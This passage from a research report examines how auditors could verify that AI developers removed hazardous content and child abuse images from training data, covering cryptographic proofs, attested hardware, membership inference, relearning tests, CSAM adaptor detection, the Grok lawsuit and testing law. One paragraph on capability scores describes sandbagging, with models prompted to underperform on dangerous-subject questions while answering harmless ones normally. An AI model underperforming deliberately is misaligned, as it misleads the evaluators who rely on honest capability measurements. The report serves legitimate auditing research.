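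Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues applied this to training in a system called ZkAudit (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). The developer publishes commitments to its data and its model, with a proof that training on that data produced the model. Anyone can then propose a test of the hidden data, and the developer runs it and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct. One test compared every training image with a work whose owner suspected copying. If the test used a hazard classifier instead, a developer could in principle prove how many of its training documents the classifier flags, without revealing any of them.

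The difficulty is that the proofs are slow and expensive to produce. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated the system on a small recommender and on MobileNet, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, although checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The copying test cost $108 for 1,020 images. At that price per image, testing the roughly 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would cost about $600 million.

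Newer systems handle much larger models, but mostly for fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how long their proofs take. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, three months of pretraining would need about 250 years of proving on the same hardware. The real figure would presumably be higher, because pretraining changes every weight.

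A developer could avoid most of that by proving only some of the steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that prove randomly chosen parts of training. Sampling brings back the problem in the table above, because a few undeclared steps would probably fall outside the sample. The paper also notes that such proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

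*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) reduces the computation needed by linking a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. The aim is to show a hospital, for instance, that a model has learned from approved records. This is useful to the hospital but gives little support to a removal claim, because the model could also have been trained on other documents.

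*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some passages of text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't adjust the model to the auditor's choice. For a 512-token passage, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with one of 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The researchers obtained these times by adding up measurements of separate parts of the calculation, so a complete proof might take longer.

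An auditor could use zkLLMPoT to prove that a secret model predicts technical virology text poorly, which would be some evidence that it lacks that knowledge. The result wouldn't show whether the developer had filtered the data or suppressed the knowledge later. The auditor could also use zkLLMPoT to prove the model's loss on a particular document, which can be used for membership inference, a statistical test of whether that document was in the training data.

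### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the owner of the machine can't secretly alter it. The chip then signs an attestation, which is a statement that identifies the program and its result. For training, the attestation could establish that a program with a certain hash read only the files under a certain Merkle root and produced a model with a certain hash.

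If this worked as intended, it would prevent even one undeclared document from entering training, whereas random replay has a 99 percent chance of missing one. The auditor would read the program, confirm that it loads data only from the committed files, and check the signature. Every processor in the training cluster would have to take part, since undeclared data could enter through any that didn't.

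The auditor would have to trust the hardware instead of the developer, which, as Xia and colleagues point out, means trusting the chip's manufacturer and its implementation of the protected area. Namazi and colleagues note that such hardware is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as memory traffic. These attacks could expose the developer's confidential data and undermine the auditor's trust in the hardware. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training from gradients, cites one such attack, CipherSteal, which recovers the input data of neural networks running in protected hardware.

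*OVIG* also cites Laminator, a 2024 prototype that uses hardware attestation to issue verifiable "property cards" for machine-learning models. Few such prototypes have been published, and none appears to have covered the pretraining of a model as large as current commercial ones.

Attestation also can't make up for bad inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can guarantee that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a chip could attest that training used the output of a developer's filter even if the filter missed half of the hazardous documents.

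Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each snapshot to a declared training transcript. An undeclared training run would leave snapshots that fit no transcript. The plan targets very large runs and doesn't cover small-scale training or fine-tuning. Shavit also notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

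Whichever method the auditor uses certifies a particular set of weights, but the developer might offer customers a different one. Anyone who downloads an open model can compare its hash with that of the certified weights. Users of a model that runs on the developer's servers see only its answers, so the developer would need to prove or attest which weights produced them. Secure hardware is far more practical for this than zero-knowledge proofs, because proving each answer takes a lot of computation.

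### Midtraining, post-training and borrowed models

A developer could prove everything about pretraining and still add hazardous material later, so the methods have to cover the later stages too. They differ a great deal in how well they do this, and in what they can establish about the content of the data:

| Method | Later training stages | Evidence about content |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | Data fixed before each stage, but not reinforcement learning | Auditor can read all declared data |
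| *Training Witnesses* | Any stage in principle, tested on pretraining | Whether exact passages are present |
| ZkAudit | Tested on fine-tuning of small image models | Result of any computable test |
| zkLLMPoT | Any finished model | None about the data |
| Secure hardware | Any stage that runs entirely on attested chips | Result of any program run on the data |

Midtraining is the easiest case. Choi and colleagues allow a developer to receive its data in several instalments, as long as it commits to each one and computes a new seed before training on it. The memorisation test may be less reliable during midtraining, because they found that the effect weakens near the end of training, when updates to the weights are smaller.

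Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model writes its own answers during training and learns from their scores, so nobody can commit to the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply here. The method in *Training Witnesses* could record the answers as they arrive, since it works for any self-contained rule for updating the weights. But the certificate would not establish where the answers came from, and the model might have copied a hazardous passage from a website it consulted during training.

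Zero-knowledge proofs are closest to being practical for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties each proof to a written data policy, and a developer that swaps in a sample the policy forbids can't produce a valid proof. But the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so the original model might already contain what the policy forbids. *Training Witnesses* has the same limitation when a run starts from existing weights, because the verifier can inspect those weights but can't tell what text went into them. To cover the model's whole history, the developer would need a chain of certificates beginning with the random weights at the start of pretraining, each later certificate starting from the exact weights at which the previous one ended.

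Even that chain would miss knowledge the final model gained from other models, such as DeepSeek's specialists or the Gemini model whose text the Olmo 3 team used. An accurate certificate for the final model would not cover the documents those other models learned from. The auditor would also need certificates for the specialists and one for Gemini, which only Google could provide.

### From an absent document to absent content

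An auditor who knows exactly which documents the developer used can establish that a particular document was absent. A removal claim is much broader, because it means that no document of a certain kind was present.

The exclusion queries in *Training Witnesses* compare exact sequences of tokens, so they can show that a known laboratory protocol was not in the training data in its original wording. Like any search for exact phrases, they would miss a translation or paraphrase, and an auditor who has only the hashes can't search by meaning instead.

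To make a claim about a whole category of content, the auditor needs a test that can recognise the category, such as a classifier, and evidence that the developer ran it on the committed data. The auditor could then state how many documents in the model's training data a named classifier flagged at a named threshold. That would be much better than any statement developers now make. It would still not count the hazardous documents that the classifier misses, and cryptography can't help the classifier find them.

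Secure hardware could produce such a statement with fairly little extra computing, since running the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took about a quarter of one percent as much computing as training. Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow to cover a whole corpus and are better suited to samples. One system that Xia and colleagues review proves the output of a model with 124 million parameters at up to 174 tokens a minute. If a classifier of that size ran at the same speed, proving its results for the 6 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would take one machine about 65,000 years. Proving them for a random sample of 12,000 documents with 500 tokens each would take about 24 days.

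Some decisions about what counts as hazardous need a human expert, which limits what a developer can prove without revealing the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies calculations that depend on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. It shows that no general method can prove all such calculations in zero knowledge, even if the prover and verifier may take far longer than the calculation does. An efficient method does exist if the source cryptographically signs each answer.

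An auditor could apply this to a random sample. Specialists would read the sampled documents and sign a verdict on each, and the developer would publish a proof that the signed verdicts belong to documents under the committed root and that, for example, none of the verdicts is "hazardous". The public could check the result without seeing the documents, but the developer would still have to give the specialists access to them.

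## What tests of the finished model reveal about its training data

An auditor who has neither the training corpus nor a certificate linking that corpus to the model can still test the model. Most results are weak evidence about a removal claim, because very different training data can produce the same behaviour. The most useful tests check for traces that a model would be very unlikely to have unless it had trained on a particular text.

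### What a capability score can show

WMDP, the public test used in both text-filtering experiments, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They left out the most sensitive details so that they could publish the questions. The test mostly measures recall of published science, which is close to what a filter removes.

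Newer tests are more practical. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. *Cybench* (2024) gives a model 40 tasks from hacking competitions and lets it run commands. Although such tests are better evidence of what a model could help someone do, they reveal less about its training data, because a good score also depends on reasoning and general programming skill.

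A model can score low even if its developer filtered nothing. A chat model may refuse to answer, which scoring software typically counts as wrong. The developer may also have used unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues used it to lower one model's score on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent without changing its pretraining data. Anthropic's filtered model had almost the same score, 30.8 percent on WMDP questions. A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, prompted leading models to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while answering harmless ones normally.

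A high score is also ambiguous, because the model may have worked out the answers from textbook science, found them with a web search, or learned them from lawful texts that even a good filter would keep.

An auditor can weigh a score by comparing how likely it would be with and without filtering:

odds of filtering after the test = odds before × P(score if filtered) ÷ P(score if not filtered)

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

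| Version tested | Score | Probability if filtered | Probability if not filtered | Chance that the data was filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | Low | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Chat version | High | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Raw version, no tools | Low | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Raw version, no tools | High | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The raw version is the model at the end of pretraining, before the developer trained it to refuse requests. Testing this version rules out several other explanations for a score, so each score is much stronger evidence of whether the developer removed the hazardous content. But the auditor has to trust that the developer handed over the original and did not apply unlearning first.

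The real probabilities are hard to estimate because an auditor usually has no otherwise identical, unfiltered model for comparison. Researchers in the filtering experiments did, and Anthropic's two models differed by only 2.9 percentage points. An auditor can partly make up for this by comparing scores across subjects. If a model matches its competitors in ordinary biology but scores 15 points below them on hazardous biology, the developer has probably targeted hazardous biology specifically, though it could have used unlearning instead of filtering.

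### Testing whether the model saw a particular text

Membership inference tests one text at a time. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ,

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. The auditor concludes that the text was in the training data if its loss falls below some threshold.

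A text's loss depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. A model will have a low loss on a standard safety warning even if it never saw that particular copy, and it may have a high loss on a page of unusual laboratory notes that was in its training data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several such attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public corpus called the Pile. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. The researchers attribute this to training with few passes over a huge dataset, which leaves little trace of any one document, and to the similarity between texts in the corpus and many texts outside it. They also found that some apparent successes came from comparing older texts with newer ones, so the attacks were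 detecting when a text was written rather than whether it was in the corpus.

In a stronger method, LiRA, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that text better match the target model's loss. Suppose, for illustration, that losses average 2.9 in models trained on the text and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the odds were even beforehand, a target model with a loss of 2.9 is about 1.6 times as likely to have trained on the text as not.

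*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) scaled LiRA up to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1 percent of unseen texts will catch only about 6 percent of the seen ones. For a commercial model, the auditor would also have to train reference models of comparable size, which only a few companies could afford.

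Work in 2026 has not removed these obstacles. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) proposes a score that corrects for how uncertain the model's predictions are, which under some conditions reduces the noise without shrinking the gap between seen and unseen texts. It still describes pretraining data as challenging to detect, partly because a paraphrased training text may keep its sensitive information without matching the original string. This limitation matters for checking a removal claim because an auditor cares more about the information than the wording.

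Many of these tests also need the model's token probabilities, which developers often don't give to customers. A developer could supply the probabilities with a zkLLMPoT proof. Alternatively, the attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) needs only the model's written answers. It has the model continue the opening of a text several times and measures how many word sequences the model's versions share with the text's actual continuation.

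### Why a positive result may prove nothing

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) raise the main objection to membership inference tests in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. To convince a court or a regulator, an auditor has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that false-positive rate properly would require copies of the same model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company can make.

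Auditors often estimate a test's false-positive rate by running it on substitute texts, such as articles published after the model's training ended. But those articles differ from older texts in other ways, including the events and terms they mention. A false-positive rate of 1 percent on new articles therefore does not mean a rate of 1 percent on an old virology paper that dozens of other papers have quoted.

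A negative result is even less useful. When a test misses 94 percent of the texts that were in the training data, an auditor should expect to find nothing whether or not the developer filtered the data. Membership inference could at best refute a removal claim, by showing that some hazardous document was in the data.

### Random strings, whole collections and recitation

The same four researchers accept two kinds of evidence as sound because both have a believable false-positive rate. One is a random string planted in a document before training. Suppose a publisher picks one of 1,000 strings at random and prints it in a paper. After training, the auditor measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the paper, the printed string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

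A publisher could test a developer's filter by printing a different random string in each of 100 virology papers that the developer's definition of hazardous content covers, and in each of 100 botany papers that it doesn't. If the model recognised 60 of the botany strings and none of the virology ones, the developer had very probably kept the virology papers out of training. Without the botany papers, an auditor couldn't tell whether the filter had worked or the model was just poor at memorising strings. A model may well not memorise a string that appears only once, so the publisher might have to repeat each one within its paper. The developer's cleaning software might also remove anything that looks like gibberish. The publisher would have to add the strings before the developer collects its data.

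The other kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, in which the auditor gives the model the opening of a text and checks whether it recites the rest. If a model that had never seen a passage had a 1 in 4 chance of guessing each next token, its chance of getting 50 in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The auditor has to turn off web search and choose passages that appear in only one source, because the model could have learned a widely quoted passage from a quotation. If the model recites a passage that the developer's definition of hazardous content plainly covers, that would refute a claim to have removed all such content. If it fails to recite a passage, that is only weak evidence that the passage was removed, because models mainly memorise text they see many times.

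A third approach tests whole collections of text. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many paragraphs to judge whether whole documents and sets of documents were in the training data. They describe the result as the first successful membership inference on pretrained language models.

Averaging over many documents can reveal an effect that is too small to detect in one. Suppose that training on a document lowers its loss by 0.02 on average, while losses vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5. With n seen and n unseen documents, the uncertainty in the difference between their average losses is 0.5 × √(2/n), which falls to a third of the effect when n is about 11,000. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of more than 24,000 hazardous papers, which would be large enough.

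The auditor would also need thousands of similar papers that were certainly not in the model's training data. Unpublished drafts might work, but few fields have that many, and any systematic difference between the two sets of papers would look like evidence of training. This approach is suited to testing whether a developer trained on a whole journal archive, but it would not find 50 documents that slipped through a filter.

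### How fast a model relearns

Relearning tests address a different ambiguity, between a model that never acquired some knowledge and one that has it but doesn't use it. The auditor trains the model a little further and watches how quickly its score recovers. The choice of training text matters more than the speed:

| Text used for further training | What a quick recovery suggests |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The model already had the knowledge |
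| Some of the hazardous facts, with the test on others | The model already had the knowledge, if the facts don't imply one another |
| The same facts as in the test | Very little, since the model may have just learned them |

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of models treated with the WMDP team's unlearning method. Ten such examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge had evidently been there all along. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports a similar result. After training on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to erase, models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on other, independent facts, which they had evidently retained as well.

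By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not regain the hazardous knowledge after training on Wikipedia text, and went thousands of steps of training on relevant biology without regaining it. One would expect this if the knowledge was really missing.

How quickly a model learns from relevant text is harder to interpret. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested and the filtered models in *DETER* quickly caught up on material missing from their original training data. Fast learning therefore doesn't prove that the developer had merely suppressed the knowledge. An auditor would need a baseline, such as the time the same model takes to learn an equally difficult subject known to be new to it. Slow learning is better evidence that the knowledge was absent, unless the developer has trained the model to resist further training.

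Even a convincing test result is only indirect evidence about the training data. If further training on unrelated material brings back expert virology knowledge, the claim that the model lacks that knowledge is false, but the developer may still have run its filter. The tests also require access to the model's weights, or at least a way to train it further, and the more informative tests require hazardous text.

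### Testing image generators without making images

Auditors can't run the basic capability test for CSAM on image generators, because generating such images is illegal for any purpose in the United States and many other countries. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) worked with the child-safety organisation Thorn to develop a method that avoids generating them. The method examines LoRA adaptors, small add-ons that people train to specialise an open image generator and then share online.

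An image generator of this kind starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps. The method, called Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. Attach the add-on to the generator and feed in random noise, with no prompt.
2. Run the steps and record the activity in selected layers inside the model, without ever converting the result into an image.
3. Average the recordings over the steps and over many samples of noise.
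4. Give the averages to a simple classifier that has learned from add-ons of known type.

The team tested the method on three widely used generators. The tests for ordinary and adult content used about 1,000 add-ons from the sharing site CivitAI. Authorised organisations held the add-ons for CSAM, and the researchers never handled abuse images.

| Generator | CSAM add-ons tested | Caught | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
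|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The last column applies the same reasoning as for a clean random sample, with 95 percent confidence. It assumes that the tested add-ons are typical of those in circulation, but nobody knows whether they are. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying CSAM add-ons. That figure is right for the CSAM add-ons it caught but leaves out false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of ordinary add-ons for FLUX and under 1 percent for the other two generators. A site that receives 100,000 harmless FLUX add-ons would therefore get about 4,200 false alarms. Some of the adult add-ons it flagged may really have been trained on abuse images.

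In the researchers' sample, people who made adult add-ons tended to use settings that produce larger changes to the model, so a classifier could score well by measuring size alone. To check for this, the researchers scaled every add-on to the same size. The AUC of a rival method that reads the raw weights then fell from 0.92 to 0.83 in telling ordinary from adult add-ons, while Gaussian probing did slightly better than before.

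In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examined add-ons to image generators (LoRAs) without running the generator. They took the direction of the strongest change that an add-on makes in each layer. In the simplest case, the change is an output direction multiplied by a cue that triggers it. For example, an output direction of (3, 4) and a cue of (2, 1) give a grid with rows (6, 3) and (8, 4), in which each column is a multiple of (3, 4). This stays true if every number is doubled or the cue is replaced with (1, 5). The direction therefore shows what the add-on adds to the picture, whatever word triggers it.

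The team used harmless add-ons trained on faces of different ages as a stand-in for illegal ones. A classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an average AUC of 0.993, and separated seven types of subject across 957 add-ons with an AUC of 0.976. The classifier has not been shown to work on illegal add-ons, which Suriyakumar and colleagues did test in their own study.

Neither method can yet check a removal claim about pretraining. Both detect a small, concentrated change to a generator whose unmodified version is available for comparison. A few hundred abuse images among billions would leave a much fainter trace, and there is no version of the model trained without them to compare. A classifier would also need examples of models known to have been pretrained on such images and others known not to have been. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work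 on pretrained models alone. For now, the two methods are a good check on what people add to a generator after its release.

### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

A lawsuit against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, shows how much depends on evidence that outsiders don't have. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes it as apparently the first publicly reported suit to allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An abuse survivor identified as Jane Doe filed it in a federal court in California on 26 August 2026, on behalf of a proposed class of victims. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that she is seeking damages under a law that allows at least $150,000 per violation.

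The plaintiff argues first from Grok's outputs. Images of her abuse have circulated for about 20 years, and child-protection organisations have their hashes. Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* reports her lawyers' claim that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used such hashes to identify AI-generated images of her on X, the social network that also belongs to xAI's parent company, SpaceX. Her second argument starts from xAI's terms of service. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* explains that the terms treat anything posted on X as training material, from which she infers that Grok probably ingested abuse images posted there. She makes the same argument about Grok's own outputs, which could feed back into training.

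The match is potentially strong evidence that the new images depict her, but much weaker evidence about Grok's training data, because Grok can also edit pictures that users upload. If someone uploaded an old abuse image and asked for a new version, the output could match the original's fingerprint even if the training data contained no such image. A close match in layout is at least as consistent with editing as with memorization. The kind of hash also matters, because a cryptographic match would mean that the file was an exact copy of a known one, not a new image.

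xAI's terms of service establish what data it may use, but not what it used or filtered out first. The complaint is more cautious on this point than the lawyers' public statements. In one, they accuse xAI of "knowingly training its models" on abuse images, while a passage from the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* begins, "If such material entered training".

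An earlier suit, from January 2026, relied even more heavily on outputs. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, it alleged that xAI doesn't use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content from its training data, and that Grok couldn't have made the deepfakes if xAI had used them. But Friedrich and colleagues still got unsafe images from image generators trained only on images rated safe, so although xAI may not have filtered its data, the deepfakes aren't proof of that.

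xAI and SpaceX did not respond to reporters' requests for comment on the August suit. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's outputs, and the company issued a statement, which Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes at length. It says that classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after", and blames users who deliberately got around the safeguards. The quoted passages do not mention training data. Even if every word is accurate, the statement doesn't answer the allegation, since screening outputs is compatible with any training set.

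Records inside the company could settle most of this:

- The logs for the images in question would show whether a user had uploaded a picture. If the user typed only words and Grok reproduced a specific known image in detail, that would be strong evidence of training on it.
- Hashes of every image and video frame in the training data could be compared with the child-protection lists. A confirmed match would prove the allegation about the data. Finding none would be weaker evidence for xAI, because altered and unlisted images would not match, and somebody would have to establish that the records were complete.
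- Records of which posts from X went into training, when, and after what scans would show whether posts with known abuse images got through.

Jane Doe has also asked the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. Those files may be the best evidence of what Grok trained on, so the company would need to record their hashes, and where each file appeared in the training data, before deleting them.

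## Who may lawfully inspect the data, and under what conditions

A court can order xAI to produce the records that would decide the Grok lawsuit. Most auditors have no such power, and they might break the law by inspecting the data even if the developer agrees. Possessing abuse images is a crime, a list of search terms for weapons knowledge is itself dangerous, and web text is full of personal data. Developers also treat their training data as a trade secret, and many are defending copyright suits over it. Each of these problems has solutions, but most of the solutions limit what the auditor can conclude.

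### Abuse images under US law

US federal law has no general exception for people who possess child sexual abuse material in order to check a dataset. A U.S. Department of Justice manual entry, last updated in 2000, describes one narrow defence for a person who had fewer than three items and promptly reported them to law enforcement or took steps to destroy them. This might protect an auditor who finds a single image by accident, but not one who downloads a dataset to search for a large number of them.

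Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who can do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | Access CSAM | Access hashes of it | Train software on it | Generate it to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
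| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An independent auditor counts as a member of the general public and can't get even the hashes without a partner. Police have the widest powers but, as Kale and colleagues point out, may lack the budget or technical expertise to use them. Hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access to CSAM for building detection tools, and an auditor might be able to negotiate similar access.

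Platforms must report CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. Scanning training data therefore brings a developer reporting work and bad publicity, as it did for Amazon, and a developer can avoid both by never scanning. Before an audit begins, the developer and the auditor should agree on who will report any matches.

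An auditor probably can't avoid the possession laws by storing abuse images in another form. According to Mai and colleagues, US Justice Department guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom's guidance for online services also covers links to abuse images, so even a list of links such as LAION-5B could cause difficulties.

The law on AI-generated sexual images of children makes it harder to count the illegal images in a dataset. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards, which a classifier cannot determine from an image. In England and Wales, photorealistic generated images of this kind are illegal whether or not they are obscene, and a separate offence covers some cartoons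 and drawings. An auditor could therefore have to report a different total for each jurisdiction.

Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who made sense of Amazon's reports, argues in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* for a narrow federal safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution. Arkansas already has an exception for such testing, but it doesn't protect against federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to allow a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", which would have the same limit. Pfefferkorn's proposal is aimed at companies testing their own models, so an outsider searching training data might need a separate exception.

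### The PROACTIV bill

One US bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, addresses training data directly. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it on 22 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. NIST would work with NCMEC, the Justice Department and others. The framework would cover only data that developers or their suppliers collected with web crawlers or scraping tools. It apparently would not cover licensed collections or uploads from a company's own users.

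In return, courts would have to dismiss any "cause of action" against a developer or data collector over work done in accordance with the framework. The protection would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. It has two gaps that matter for verification:

- It names developers and data collectors but not outside auditors, so an auditor would gain nothing unless a court treated it as one of them.
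- "Cause of action" normally means a civil claim. The existing law that shields platforms when they report CSAM mentions criminal charges as well, so the bill's narrower wording may leave the risk of prosecution in place.

The bill could still help auditors indirectly, because a federal framework would give them a published standard for judging a developer's scanning. Neither EU nor Californian disclosure rules provide one.

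### Britain's testing defence

The UK has created a route to lawful testing, but nobody can use it yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a government minister to make regulations that protect authorised people from prosecution for certain offences they commit while testing technology. These include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, set fines for breaches and charge fees to recover costs.

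The government wanted to allow tests of models. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

The Act lets the minister choose the testers. The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the section does not exclude universities or auditing firms. In the press release, the government also promises a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government told the House of Lords that authorisation would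 be "subject to rigorous conditions".

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the minister power to make the regulations. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues still described the defence as "not yet operational".

It's unclear whether the defence will ever cover a search of training data. Under the Act, the purpose of testing must be to investigate whether technology may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or to test whether it can be used to create it. An auditor could argue that a model's training data is evidence of how it was made, and that the Act covers activities "in connection with" a test. Possession is also among the listed offences. But an auditor checking a removal claim wants to know what the data contained, regardless of what the model can create. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes the defence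 as letting organisations possess image generators for testing, and does not mention datasets.

A search that forms part of a model test therefore has a reasonable chance of being covered, while a search of a dataset alone is much less likely to be. The minister could settle part of the question by naming training data in the regulations, at least for searches connected with a model test. Otherwise, an auditor would have to rely on an older defence in British law for people with a "legitimate reason" to possess an image, and would learn whether a court accepted that reason only after a prosecution had begun.

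For now, the best arrangement in both countries is the one David Thiel used for LAION-5B, in which software compares fingerprints and hotline staff look at the matches. An auditor can choose the sample, check that the scan covered all the data and count the confirmed matches without seeing an image. The auditor depends on the judgement of the hotline's analysts, who are better at recognising abuse material than most auditors would be. The arrangement also spares other people from viewing the material, which Kale and colleagues warn can cause trauma.

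### Dangerous knowledge and classified information

An auditor can usually read published biology and chemistry lawfully, but a list of what to search for is itself hazardous, and a list of the matches is even more so.

The law can restrict such material even when it is compiled from public information. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can count as an excuse, but as with abuse images, the researcher might have to prove it in court.

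US rules on nuclear information are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. The Department of Energy also tells people with security clearances not to comment on classified information that appears in public, because their comments could confirm that it is accurate. A cleared expert who marked a web page as a hazardous match would be making such a comment. The list of matches might then be classified, and the developer's staff might not be allowed to see which of their own documents were on it.

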